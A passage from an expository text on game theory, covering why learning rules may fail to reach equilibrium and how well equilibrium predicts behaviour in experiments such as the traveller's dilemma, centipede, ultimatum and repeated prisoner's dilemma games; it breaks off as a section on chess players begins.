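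This is a strong result, but the equilibrium the players reach is one of the many that the folk theorem allows. The grain of truth condition is also hard to satisfy. John Nachbar, whose objection Foster and Young set out, showed how naturally it can fail. Suppose Rowena and Colin play the coin game, where she wins if the coins match, and each believes that the other is tossing a biased coin whose bias is unknown. After almost any history, one side looks slightly better to each player, who then shows that side for certain. These rational replies aren't coin tosses, so neither player gives any probability to what the other is really doing, even though their beliefs look open-minded.

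*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games, no initial beliefs will let rational players learn to predict each other's behavior. In the paper's example, the winner of each round gets a prize, such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, that depends on which sides the coins show. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

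Suppose Rowena and Colin both predict well. If Rowena is certain to show heads, Colin foresees it and is certain to show tails. She foresees that too, so she should have shown tails. At least one of them must therefore be randomizing. But a rational player randomizes only if both sides are exactly equally good for that player. If Colin thinks Rowena will show heads with probability 0.127, he will randomize only if his preferences over the prizes make the two sides equally good at exactly that probability. Those preferences could lie anywhere in a continuous range, while the history of play can have led him to only a limited number of forecasts, so the probability that the two sides are exactly equally good for him is zero.

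That argument covers players who care only about the current round. The theorem extends it to players who look ahead, whatever their beliefs. It assumes that players learn only from observed actions and that each player's payoffs include a small random change known only to that player. Under these conditions, at least one player never learns to predict the other. The forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

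The proof depends on perfect rationality. A player who sometimes errs when two options are nearly equal, as in quantal response equilibrium, randomizes and is easier to predict in this sense. An outside observer may also predict play better than the players do. Foster and Young point out that average behaviour can still match an equilibrium, as it does under fictitious play in games like this one.

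### Rules that cannot work in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell study learning rules without assuming that players are rational. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on everyone's current behaviour and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play, the replicator equation and most other rules that people might be expected to follow are uncoupled, since other players' behaviour is much easier to observe than their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium.

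One of their proofs uses a game for three players, who each show heads or tails. Ann wants to differ from Bob, Bob from Cara, and Cara from Ann. In the only equilibrium, each shows heads half the time. Suppose Bob and Cara do this, but Ann shows heads 52 percent of the time. If Cara's payoffs were slightly different, this would be the equilibrium, and a rule that always finds equilibria would have to leave Ann at 52 percent. Ann's rule doesn't depend on Cara's payoffs, so it must also leave her there in the original game. The same goes for the other two, so no player directly corrects their own deviation. As a result, a small region of starting points around the equilibrium keeps its volume, to a first approximation, as the players adjust, whereas it would have to shrink if play converged.

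Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result is that rational players who know their own payoffs and what the others will do are in equilibrium, but the same information isn't enough for a learning rule to bring players to equilibrium.

Random search can get around the theorem. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be sure of eventually reaching an equilibrium in pure strategies if the game has one. For example, each player can repeat a move if no one changed moves between the two rounds and the player's own move was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. With ten players, two moves each and a single equilibrium, this takes about a million rounds, because all ten have to reach the equilibrium by chance in two consecutive rounds. It would be odd to call this learning,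 and few groups of people play the same game that many times.

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) removed the other restriction, so that players may know everything about each other's payoffs. They give a two-player game, with three moves for each player, in which no rule converges if it is deterministic and continuous and leaves players where they are once they reach any equilibrium. Convergence here means that some measure of distance from equilibrium falls steadily until play reaches equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

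The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all possible behaviour has no hole in it. A rule therefore can't move every starting point continuously onto the loop, just as a drumskin can't be pulled onto its rim without tearing. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use randomness.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show how much the result depends on its assumptions. Equilibria form a loop only because of exact coincidences among the payoffs, which almost no game has. Without such coincidences, a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it from any point always converges. A similar rule works even in the 2023 game if convergence is defined more weakly.

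But players can't follow the heading-straight rule without finding the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues prove that if a computer could quickly work out each step of the rule for every game, it could quickly solve every problem in PPAD. They conjecture that the same holds for any rule that always reaches equilibrium, even one that takes an enormous number of easy steps. The conjecture remains open. So in ordinary games, the obstacle is probably that it is hard to compute where to go. The heading-straight rule also requires all the players to have already picked the same equilibrium, which learning was supposed to help them do.

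### What learning can guarantee

Simple rules do reach a weaker goal. A player's regret for not playing another move is how much more the player would have earned by playing it whenever they played their current move in the past. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, studied players who switch moves with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If everyone does this, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

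A correlated equilibrium works like the traffic light at the crossing. Something selects a combination of moves and tells each player only their own move, and no player gains by disobeying. Learners don't need an actual light, because their shared history can serve the same purpose.

This guarantee rules out some behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player regrets every act of cooperation by at least 1, so cooperation must become rare. The drivers who stayed in step earned nothing, although either could have earned 1/2 a round by always going. Drivers without regret must average at least 1/2. But they can have no regret whether one always goes while the other stops, they take turns, or they toss coins, so a forecaster still doesn't know which of these to expect.

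The guarantee also concerns only averages. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, an earlier version of their paper, survey work showing that day-to-day play can cycle or even be chaotic while its averages converge. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, propose starting from a game and a learning rule, and defining the solution as the whole set of behaviour in which play ends up circulating. For rock-paper-scissors, this would mean predicting the cycles themselves.

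### How often does learning fail?

An impossibility theorem can be proved with a single game in which learning fails to reach equilibrium, so it doesn't show how common such games are. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2019), Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer tested six learning rules, including fictitious play and the replicator equation, on randomly generated games. They found that convergence depends largely on best-reply cycles, in which players keep switching to their best replies and eventually return to where they began. These cycles dominate in games that have many moves and are competitive, meaning that what is good for one player tends to be bad for the other. Pangallo and his coauthors conclude that equilibrium is usually an unrealistic assumption in such games.

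A simpler calculation illustrates the pattern. Suppose two players take turns switching to their best reply in a game with random payoffs. The table gives the probability that they stop at an equilibrium.

| Moves per player | Identical payoffs | Unrelated payoffs | Opposed payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 100% | 88% | 67% |
| **10** | 100% | 48% | at most 0.01% |
| **100** | 100% | 17% | practically 0% |

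The results in the last column are less bad than they look, because average play can still converge in games with directly opposed payoffs. Real games also aren't random, and people design many of them, such as auctions and traffic rules, so that behaviour will settle.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players with few moves each, a simple rule leads to a pure-strategy equilibrium in nearly all games that have one. The rule is that players sometimes switch to a best reply and sometimes keep their current move. No rule this simple works in every game with a pure-strategy equilibrium, so a forecaster who predicts that these players will reach one will probably be right but can't be certain.

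### Bad policies that survive

The replicator equation eliminates strictly dominated policies, but this is a special property of pure imitation. In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (2011), Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that any deterministic rule meeting four mild conditions fails to eliminate such policies in some games. Two of the conditions are that the rule is continuous and that agents sometimes adopt a promising policy that nobody is using.

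A policy that is always worse than another can survive in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth policy, a twin of rock that wins, draws and loses just as rock does but always has a slightly lower payoff. Suppose that agents compare their own policy with another chosen at random, and are more likely to switch the more they would gain. When scissors is common, an agent who considers the twin finds it almost as attractive as rock, so many adopt it. Agents using the twin switch to rock only slowly, because the gain is small. This switching would eventually eliminate the twin if play settled down, but if play keeps cycling, more agents adopt the twin each time scissors becomes common again. If agents only imitated one another, fewer and fewer would adopt it, because a rare policy has few users to copy.

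Game theory's most secure prediction is that agents will not use strictly dominated policies. This prediction is reliable for agents who reason, but not for all agents who learn. It can fail for learners only when the dominated policy is just moderately worse and conditions keep changing. This gives little reason to expect people to keep making large, obvious mistakes in a stable setting.

Mistakes about untried moves can last even in a stable environment. Suppose Ann proposes how to split 10 with Bob, and both get nothing if he rejects her offer. She considers offering him 5 or 2. Offering 2 would leave her with 8 if he accepted, so it is better than offering 5 only if she thinks he will accept with a probability above 5/8. If she puts the chance at one half, she offers 5, he accepts, and she learns nothing about how he would have responded to 2, which he might have accepted every time.

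In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's policy is a best reply to that player's beliefs, which are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would follow a move nobody makes. Mailath adds that the two sides may learn at different speeds. A proposer whose offer fails loses a lot, while a responder who turns down a small offer loses little and so has little reason to learn to accept one. Proposers may therefore adapt to refusals before responders stop refusing.

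With three players, wrong beliefs can support an outcome that no Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose two business partners earn 1 each by staying together. If either leaves, an arbitrator who doesn't know which of them left awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other. They may stay together because each is sure that the arbitrator favours the other, and as long as nobody leaves, neither finds out who is wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, both would have to know the true chance that the arbitrator favours the first partner. The first would stay only if that chance were at most 1/3, and the second only if it were at least 2/3, so they couldn't both stay.

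Experimenting would correct such beliefs, but each attempt requires some sacrifice, and an agent who is confident or impatient may never think it worthwhile. Before predicting that experience will lead agents to the rational policy, a forecaster should therefore ask whether they will ever see how the alternatives turn out.

### Hawks and doves

Sometimes a model of learning predicts what equilibrium analysis alone can't. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested this in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, using a game in which players choose between an aggressive move, Hawk, and a mild one, Dove. The first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

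| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 15, 3 |
| **Dove** | 3, 15 | 9, 9 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them one player chooses Hawk and the other Dove, and in the third both choose Hawk with probability 2/3. Evolutionary models predict that the outcome depends on who meets whom. If everyone in a single population plays everyone else, Hawk earns more than Dove when fewer than two thirds choose it and less when more do, so the population should settle at two thirds Hawk. The prediction changes if there are two groups whose members play only against the other group. If more than two thirds of one group choose Hawk, members of the other do better with Dove, which makes Hawk even more attractive to the first group. One group should therefore become all hawks, earning 15 each, and the other all doves, earning 3 each.

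In each of eight sessions, 10 or 12 students played twenty periods of two minutes each and could switch moves as often as they liked. In half the periods, each student's payoff depended on everyone else's moves, and in the rest it depended only on the other group's moves. The students knew that both arrangements existed, but nobody told them which was in force, and the screen looked the same under both.

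In the single population, the share of hawks reached two thirds within seconds and stayed close to it. With two groups, the gap between the more and less hawkish group widened steadily and averaged 60 percentage points by the end of a period. The gap in the single population averaged 23 points, and chance would produce about 21. The separation was incomplete, since one or two students in each group usually didn't play like the rest. It is still impressive, because it left half the students with very little and nobody could have planned it. The players, moves and payoff table were the same in both arrangements, so a forecaster who knew only those would have had no reason to predict any difference.

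Individual students often failed to choose the better move. In the single population, only about 60 percent were using it at any moment, because the two moves had almost the same payoff. With two groups, the difference in payoff grew as the groups diverged, and the share using the better move rose to about 80 percent.

The starting point helped determine which group became the hawks. The computer assigned everyone a random first move in each period, which sometimes put one group above two thirds hawks and the other below. If the group above two thirds had also ended the previous period as the hawks, it did so again about 90 percent of the time. If the other group had, either group was about equally likely to end up as the hawks.

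## How well does the rational solution predict what people do?

The students who became hawks or doves had two minutes to try each move and watch what happened. People often face a strategic choice only once, so a forecaster who predicts equilibrium must assume they can reason their way to it. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested this with ten kinds of game that students played once for money. In each kind, behaviour closely matched the equilibrium at some payoffs, but the prediction failed badly when the researchers changed them.

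### The same equilibrium, different behaviour

In the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, an airline has lost two travellers' identical souvenirs and asks each traveller separately for the value. In Goeree and Holt's version, each player claimed between 180 and 300 cents, and both received the lower of the two claims. If the claims differed, the player with the lower claim also received a bonus, and the other paid a penalty of the same size.

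A player who expects the other to claim 300 does better by claiming 299, which gives up one cent but earns the bonus. In fact, 300 is never a best reply, whatever a player believes about the other. Once both players rule out 300, the same reasoning rules out 299, and so on down to 180. So if the bonus is more than one cent, 180 is the only claim consistent with common belief in rationality, and the only equilibrium is for both players to claim it.

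When the bonus was 180 cents, about 80 percent of the students claimed 180, as predicted. When it was 5 cents, about 80 percent claimed 300, and the average claim was about 280.

The larger the bonus, the more confident a player must be that the other will claim a high amount before doing the same. Suppose a player is choosing only between 180 and 300, and thinks the other will claim 300 with probability *p* and 180 otherwise. If the bonus is *R*, claiming 300 is better when 120*p* is greater than *R*. With a bonus of 5, *p* has to be only a little over 4 percent, but with a bonus of 180, no probability is high enough.

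The premise about beliefs failed in the 5-cent version. The students did not expect each other to follow the argument down to 180, and they were right. A claim of 180 would have earned about $1.85, while claims of 300 earned roughly $2.80 on average. The best reply to the students' actual claims was about 299, which would have earned only 3 cents more than 300.

Goeree and Holt also ran the coin game in which Rowena wants the coins to match and Colin wants them to differ. Each player earned 80 cents for a win and 40 for a loss. The experimenters then changed only what Rowena earned when both coins showed heads. In equilibrium, only Colin should adjust. Rowena should show heads as often as before, because her choices have to keep Colin indifferent and his payoffs have not changed.

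| Rowena's prize for two heads | Rowena shows heads: predicted | Observed | Colin shows heads: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80 cents** | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| **320 cents** | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| **44 cents** | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The predictions for Colin are fairly good, but the predictions for Rowena are useless in the last two rows. Yet most of these students played well. When the prize was 320 cents, heads earned the average Rowena about 85 cents and tails 74, so the 96 percent who showed heads made the better choice. Colin earned about 78 cents from tails and 42 from heads, so the 84 percent who showed tails also chose well. The other 16 percent of Colins made a mistake, and it had a large effect on Rowena's best choice. She is indifferent only if exactly 12.5 percent of Colins show heads, so 16 percent was enough to make heads the better choice for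 every Rowena.

Some students seem to have anticipated other people's mistakes. In a third game, the first player could take 80 cents or leave the decision to a second player, who could give the first player 90 cents or 20. Giving 90 always paid the second player more, so by backward induction the first player should leave the decision to the second. When giving 20 would have cost the second player 60 cents, 84 percent of first players left the decision to the second, and every second player gave them 90. When it would have cost only 2 cents, 48 percent of first players left the decision to the second, and about a quarter of those second players gave them 20. Leaving the decision to the second player was then worth about 73 cents on average, so students were right to take the 80 cents rather than rely on the other player to be rational.

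### Taking the money in the centipede game

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) tested backward induction with a version in which the money grows much faster than in the six-move game described earlier. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an account in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, calls the players Rita and Bruce. The game starts with one pot of 40 cents and another of 10 cents. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubles both pots and gives the other player a turn. The table shows the four-move version, with the share of games that ended at each point.

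| Who takes | Rita, move 1 | Bruce, move 2 | Rita, move 3 | Bruce, move 4 | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rita gets** | $0.40 | $0.20 | $1.60 | $0.80 | $6.40 |
| **Bruce gets** | $0.10 | $0.80 | $0.40 | $3.20 | $1.60 |
| **Share of games** | 7% | 36% | 37% | 15% | 5% |

Backward induction predicts that every centipede game ends at move 1. Only 1 percent of games did in a six-move version, and 15 percent in a version with higher payoffs, according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*. The 138 subjects were students from Caltech and Pasadena City College, who played about ten games each, never twice against the same person. One took the money at every opportunity, and nine never took it. One player left with $75. Someone who followed the theory would have earned $7, including $3 for showing up, according to Engineering & Science.

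Given the frequencies in the table, a selfish player should have passed at every move except the last, contrary to backward induction. If Rita passed at move 1 and took the pot at move 3, she earned about $1.07 on average, compared with 40 cents for taking it at once. Passing was also the better choice at move 2. At move 3, passing was worth about $2.20, compared with $1.60 for taking the pot, because a quarter of the Bruces who reached move 4 passed.

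The Bruces who passed at move 4 are harder to explain, since they gave up $1.60 and had no later move to gain from. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed that a few players were altruists, who cared about the other player's money as well. Selfish players who suspected this would pass early on so that the other player would take them for altruists, much as a rational player imitates tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. On this account, the payoff premise is false for a few people, and their presence makes the premise about beliefs false for everyone else.

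Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the altruism explanation with a new version of the game, in which the two pots started equal and their total never grew. Each pass moved a quarter of one pot into the other, so both a selfish player and an altruist who wanted a fair division should have taken the money at once. Yet over half the games went past the first move. Occasional mistakes and attempts to profit from other people's mistakes can explain this result, but altruism can't. Quantal response equilibrium, which includes both kinds of behavior, fitted the two sets of experiments.

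Even so, the equilibrium was a better guide in the new version. Players became much more likely to take the money after the first move, and all the games ended early. Passing no longer enlarged the total, so players had less reason to pass in the hope that the other player would pass too. In the original version, games also tended to end sooner as players gained experience, because those who had lost out began to take the money earlier. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found somewhat faster movement towards the equilibrium.

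### A low offer and a refusal

In the ultimatum game, Ann proposed how to split 10 with Bob, and both got nothing if he refused. If both players care only about money and know this about each other, the responder accepts any positive amount and the proposer offers the smallest one possible. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent of the money on average, and responders refused 16 percent of the offers.

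Both players depart from the prediction, but an offer of 40 percent may be rational for a selfish proposer. Responders typically refuse offers below 20 percent about half the time, and *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025) reports that they almost always accept 40 to 50 percent. A proposer with $10 who offers just under $2 therefore keeps about $4 on average, while one who offers $4 keeps an average of $5.70 if 95 percent of responders accept. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* makes the same point about farmers in Kenya, 89 percent of whom accepted an offer of 40 percent. At that rate, a proposer who offers $4 keeps $5.34 on average, and would do better offering $2 only if more than two thirds of responders accepted it.

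In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers $1 because a rational responder would take it has a mistaken belief about how the responder will act. The responder doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. Someone who turns down $2 knows they will get nothing, so either they made a mistake or they care about something besides money.

A simple model reduces the responder's payoff when the proposer gets more. Suppose a responder values an offer of *s* dollars out of 10 at *s* − α(10 − 2*s*), where 10 − 2*s* is how much more the proposer gets and α measures how much the responder minds the difference. Refusing leaves both with nothing, so the responder values it at 0. The responder should then accept only if *s* is at least 10α/(1 + 2α), which is $2.50 when α is 1/2 and about $3.33 when α is 1.

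If the proposer knew how much the responder minds unequal offers (α), they would offer just enough to be accepted, and nobody would ever refuse. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, give this as one reason for studying players whose beliefs may be wrong instead of looking for equilibria. A responder refuses only if they mind unequal offers and the proposer doesn't know how much. The proposer may still have judged responders correctly on average and been unlucky with this one.

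Researchers often say that responders refuse because they value fairness, which may mean that they want everyone to get a fair share or only that they dislike getting less than somebody else. The dictator game helps to distinguish these motives, because its second player has to accept whatever the first one gives. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used other researchers' data to estimate how people's concerns combine, and identified two kinds of people who refuse low ultimatum offers. One kind gives away a substantial share as dictator, and the other gives nothing. In their model, people refuse positive offers only if they dislike getting less than the other player, which counts as a form of spite. A moral concern to act as one would want everyone to act makes mildly spiteful people demand more, but cannot make people refuse by itself.

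The dictator game also shows how much of the proposers' generosity is strategic. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Christoph Engel found that dictators give about 28 percent on average. The gap between 28 and 40 percent is roughly what fear of refusal adds, although different people played the two games. The gap may vary by country. *Social preferences across different populations* pools 96 ultimatum results with 144 dictator results and finds less evidence of a difference between the two kinds of offer in poorer countries. That could mean proposers there are more generous and less strategic, but failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than finding that there is none.

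The way experimenters ask the question also affects the result. With the strategy method, responders state in advance which offers they would refuse, instead of responding to an actual offer. Game theory treats the two procedures as the same game, but Oosterbeek and colleagues found responders less willing to accept under the strategy method. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes such distortions as widely documented, but their causes as poorly understood.

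### Learning to defect near the end

Experiments have given seemingly conflicting evidence on whether people learn to defect throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, as theory predicts. Selten and Stoecker reported in 1986 that players began to defect earlier as they gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that they began later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) reanalysed the original data from five experiments with 340 subjects, then ran a larger experiment to find out why the results differed.

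In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 games with changing partners. Each game had four rounds for some students and eight for others, and everyone knew the number. Each player got 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. With the easy payoffs, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 points and the cooperator got 22. With the hard payoffs, these numbers were 81 and 5.

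To measure the risk of cooperating, Embrey and colleagues compared grim trigger with constant defection, as researchers do for games with a random end. With the easy payoffs and four rounds, grim trigger earns 204 against grim trigger, and constant defection earns 180. Against constant defection, they earn 139 and 156. Cooperating therefore gains 24 or loses 17, so it is worthwhile only if the player thinks the chance of meeting grim trigger is at least 17/41, or about 41 percent.

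| Payoffs and rounds | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard, four rounds** | 85% | fell quickly to about 20% |
| **Hard, eight rounds** | 39% | mostly 40–60%, no trend |
| **Easy, four rounds** | 41% | mostly 40–60%, no trend |
| **Easy, eight rounds** | 19% | rose to nearly 90% |

In the middle rows, people cooperated about as often with eight rounds and hard payoffs as with four rounds and easy payoffs. They should have cooperated more with eight rounds if, as many researchers think, people cooperate more in longer games because backward induction then takes more steps. The number of rounds seems to matter mainly because a longer game makes successful cooperation more valuable, without increasing what a player loses by cooperating with a defector once.

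The new data also explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Inexperienced players often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most adopted a threshold strategy, cooperating until a certain round or until somebody defected, whichever came first, and defecting from then on. In games of eight or more rounds, less than half of play fitted such a strategy at the start of each experiment, but in all but one case more than three quarters did by the end. As players stopped defecting haphazardly in the early rounds, the average first defection came later, which looked like movement away from backward induction.

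Cooperation was unravelling in a less obvious way. The best reply to a partner who will start defecting in round 7 is to start in round 6, so players should gradually start defecting earlier. In the easy eight-round games, among pairs that got past the first round without a defection, the most common round for the first defection became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

The students therefore learned the logic of the last round quickly, and cooperation in that round became rare in every version. They had less reason to apply that logic to the whole game. Embrey and colleagues estimate that in the last of the easy eight-round games, the most profitable plan was to cooperate for the first four or five rounds, not to defect throughout. As in the traveller's dilemma, the premise about beliefs was false, and the players' doubts about each other were correct.

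It is less certain how long cooperation would last. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. Cooperation fell below 10 percent fairly soon in three of the four versions, but first-round cooperation in the easy eight-round game could still be above 80 percent at the end. These simulations extend far beyond the 30 games that anybody played. If they are roughly right, backward induction describes where behaviour is heading but does little to predict what people will do within any realistic period.

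### Where the prediction succeeds

The best evidence that equilibrium predicts behavior comes from markets. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) reports experiments on ultimatum bargaining and a simple market in four countries. In the market, up to nine buyers made offers to one seller, who could accept or refuse the highest. Competition should push the price up until the seller gets nearly everything, an equilibrium as lopsided as the ultimatum game's. This happened in all four cities, but bargaining differed from the equilibrium in every city and varied between countries.

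Fair-minded people could prevent an unequal outcome in the bargaining but not in the market. This explains the different results better than a difference in selfishness, because the experimenters recruited similar subjects for both. A responder who dislikes an unequal offer can refuse it and leave the proposer with nothing. A buyer who dislikes a high price can only bid less, and then another buyer pays it. The outcome is just as unequal, and the fair-minded buyer has lost the purchase. As few as two buyers who want the profit can push the price to its equilibrium, so a forecaster needs to know much less about what everybody wants in the market than in the bargaining.

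Markets can also produce efficient outcomes without much reasoning by traders. In experiments published in 1962, Vernon Smith gave each student a private value or cost for an imaginary good and let them call out offers. Prices moved close to the theoretical competitive price within a few trading periods, even though no student knew enough to calculate it. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the traders with computer programs that made random offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. The programs still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. In such a market, the trading rules account for much of the efficiency that the theory attributes to rational agents.

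The rational solution predicts behavior nearly as well in some simple games. In a market-entry game, each player decides whether to enter a market, and entering pays more than staying out only if the number of entrants is below an announced capacity. The players can't communicate, and in equilibrium the number who enter is about equal to the capacity. When Daniel Kahneman ran the game in the 1980s, the number of entrants was so close to the capacity that he said it looked like magic to a psychologist. As with the hawks and doves, the total is predictable even though the individual choices are not.

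In an entry game, a player who expects too many others to enter should stay out, so a few rational players can offset other people's mistakes. But in the traveller's dilemma, a player who expects high claims should also make a high claim, so rational players add to the departure from equilibrium. Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr drew this distinction in 2006 to explain when a minority of selfish, rational people can make a whole group behave as economics predicts, and when a minority of other people can prevent it.

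Goeree and Holt's successful treatments fit a related pattern. When the bonus in the traveller's dilemma is large, a player who claims 300 loses a lot if the other player claims less, so players can see that a low claim is attractive without following the argument through 120 steps. Equilibrium predicts well when people lose a lot by making mistakes and others have reason to offset those mistakes. Repetition helps if players can also see the results of what they do. A forecaster can check most of these conditions before anyone plays.

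### Predicting choices that the model has not seen

Explaining an experiment's results afterwards is easier than predicting the results of the next one. To predict people's choices, a forecast needs to get right both what they believe about each other and how well they respond to those beliefs. Nash equilibrium assumes that their beliefs are correct and that they always choose a best reply to them. Goeree and Louis (2021), in *M Equilibrium*, report on experiments that asked subjects for their beliefs as well as their choices. In games with three moves for each player, people typically chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs between 45 and 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Their beliefs were better than chance but usually wrong, even after repetition.

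Goeree and Louis respond with a theory that predicts a range of behaviour instead of a single point. It requires only that people choose better moves more often than worse ones, and that their beliefs, right or wrong, rank the moves in the correct order. In the coin game with the 320-cent prize, Rowena's and Colin's choices both follow the predicted rankings, although they are far from the Nash equilibrium. The theory can still be refuted, because in a game with three players and three moves each, any one of these ranges covers less than half a percent of the possible behaviour.

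Other researchers want more exact forecasts and score models on held-out data, usually by the probability the model assigned to the choices people made. A pure equilibrium prediction scores very poorly by this standard, because a single choice that it rules out reduces the probability of the whole data set to zero. A fair test of equilibrium therefore has to allow for players' mistakes.

In *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games* (2017), Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five models in this way on ten published data sets, including Goeree and Holt's. The best of the existing models was Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson's from 1994, which assumes that people reason only a limited number of steps and make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. It predicted better than quantal response equilibrium, which allows only for mistakes, and level-k, which allows only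 for wrong beliefs. People apparently depart from the theory in both ways.

The winning model worked less well as an explanation. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that its fitted parameters did not make sense as descriptions of the kinds of player it was supposed to contain. They next arrived at a cognitive hierarchy model with quantal errors, which was simpler, predicted better and had more plausible parameters.

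The data sets in that comparison came from games that researchers had designed to make a point. Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths avoided this by having a computer generate more than 2,400 two-player games for *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025). They collected over 90,000 decisions and trained a neural network on part of them. The network predicted the remaining choices better than the leading behavioural theories did, so those theories were missing something systematic. The researchers then simplified the network and found that people reason less about each other and choose less accurately in more complex games. Estimates of a person's precision or depth of reasoning in a simple game are therefore unlikely to hold in a complicated one.

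A harder test is to predict what people will do in new kinds of games. In *General Social Agents* (2025), Benjamin Manning and John Horton gave language models instructions based on behavioural theory, and used people's choices in a few familiar games to select among the instructions. They then drew 1,500 games at random from a set of 883,320 new ones. On average, the models with the selected instructions predicted people's first choices in these games better than equilibrium did, and better than the same models without instructions.

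Predictions from one game to another are still not very exact. When Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used preferences estimated elsewhere to predict ultimatum play, they correctly predicted which kinds of people refuse offers, but the minimum acceptable offers were well below those in earlier studies. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025), in *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, predict ultimatum offers from dictator offers and report good agreement. Their data came from a small student experiment with €1 to divide, and their model treats giving money away as a sign of randomness, so a generous dictator counts as irrational. Generosity and randomness would imply different behaviour if, for example, the recipient were richer.

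### Forecasting real conflicts

All these comparisons use games whose rules everybody knows. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green instead compared forecasting methods on six real conflicts, with the names disguised. In one, artists had occupied a major museum to demand financial support from their government. Green described each conflict and the people involved, and asked for a choice from a short list of possible outcomes. Game theorists made predictions individually, as did other participants, mostly students, who used no particular method. A third group role-played the conflict, and Green used their decision as the forecast.

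| Method | Participants | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaided judgement** | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| **Game theorists** | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| **Role-playing** | 933 | 158 | 64% |

Unaided judgement was about as accurate as guessing. The game theorists did somewhat better, and students who had never studied conflict were much more accurate when they acted out the conflicts. A plausible reason is that working out what each side would do and how the other would respond soon becomes too complicated for one person, whereas role-players only have to respond to what the other side has just said.

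A common objection is that Green tested game theorists rather than game theory. He did not require them to write down players, payoffs and beliefs, and a short description of a conflict may not contain enough information to do so. Some may have relied on ordinary judgement. Their 37 percent therefore shows how well these experts forecast, not how accurate equilibrium analysis is. But people who want a forecast usually have to ask an expert, so the result still matters in practice.

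The comparison also varied the people along with the method. One game theorist worked alone, while several role-players spent time interacting, so some of the difference could come from the number of people and the effort involved. Separating these effects would require having game theorists act out the conflicts and groups of students discuss them without taking roles.

Green also chose the conflicts and wrote the descriptions and possible answers knowing how each conflict had ended, so he could have unintentionally included details that steered role-players towards the real outcome. Although there were many forecasts, they covered only six conflicts, and a different six might have given a different ranking. In a 2005 follow-up that extended the comparison to eight conflicts, role-players were still right about 62 percent of the time, but the game theorists' advantage over unaided students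 had almost disappeared. The evidence for role-playing is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that game theorists forecast better than other people.

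## Do expertise, high stakes or an explanation of the argument close the gap?

Most of the people in these experiments were students playing unfamiliar games for small sums. A defender of the theory can reply that it describes agents who know what they are doing and have something to lose. Researchers have tested this reply by studying chess grandmasters, professional footballers and power companies. They have also explained the rational policy to people and checked whether those people then followed it.

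### Chess players in the centipede game

Chess players spend years working out what the opponent will do several moves ahead, so they should be good at backward induction. Two research teams gave tournament players the same six-move centipede game and got opposite results.

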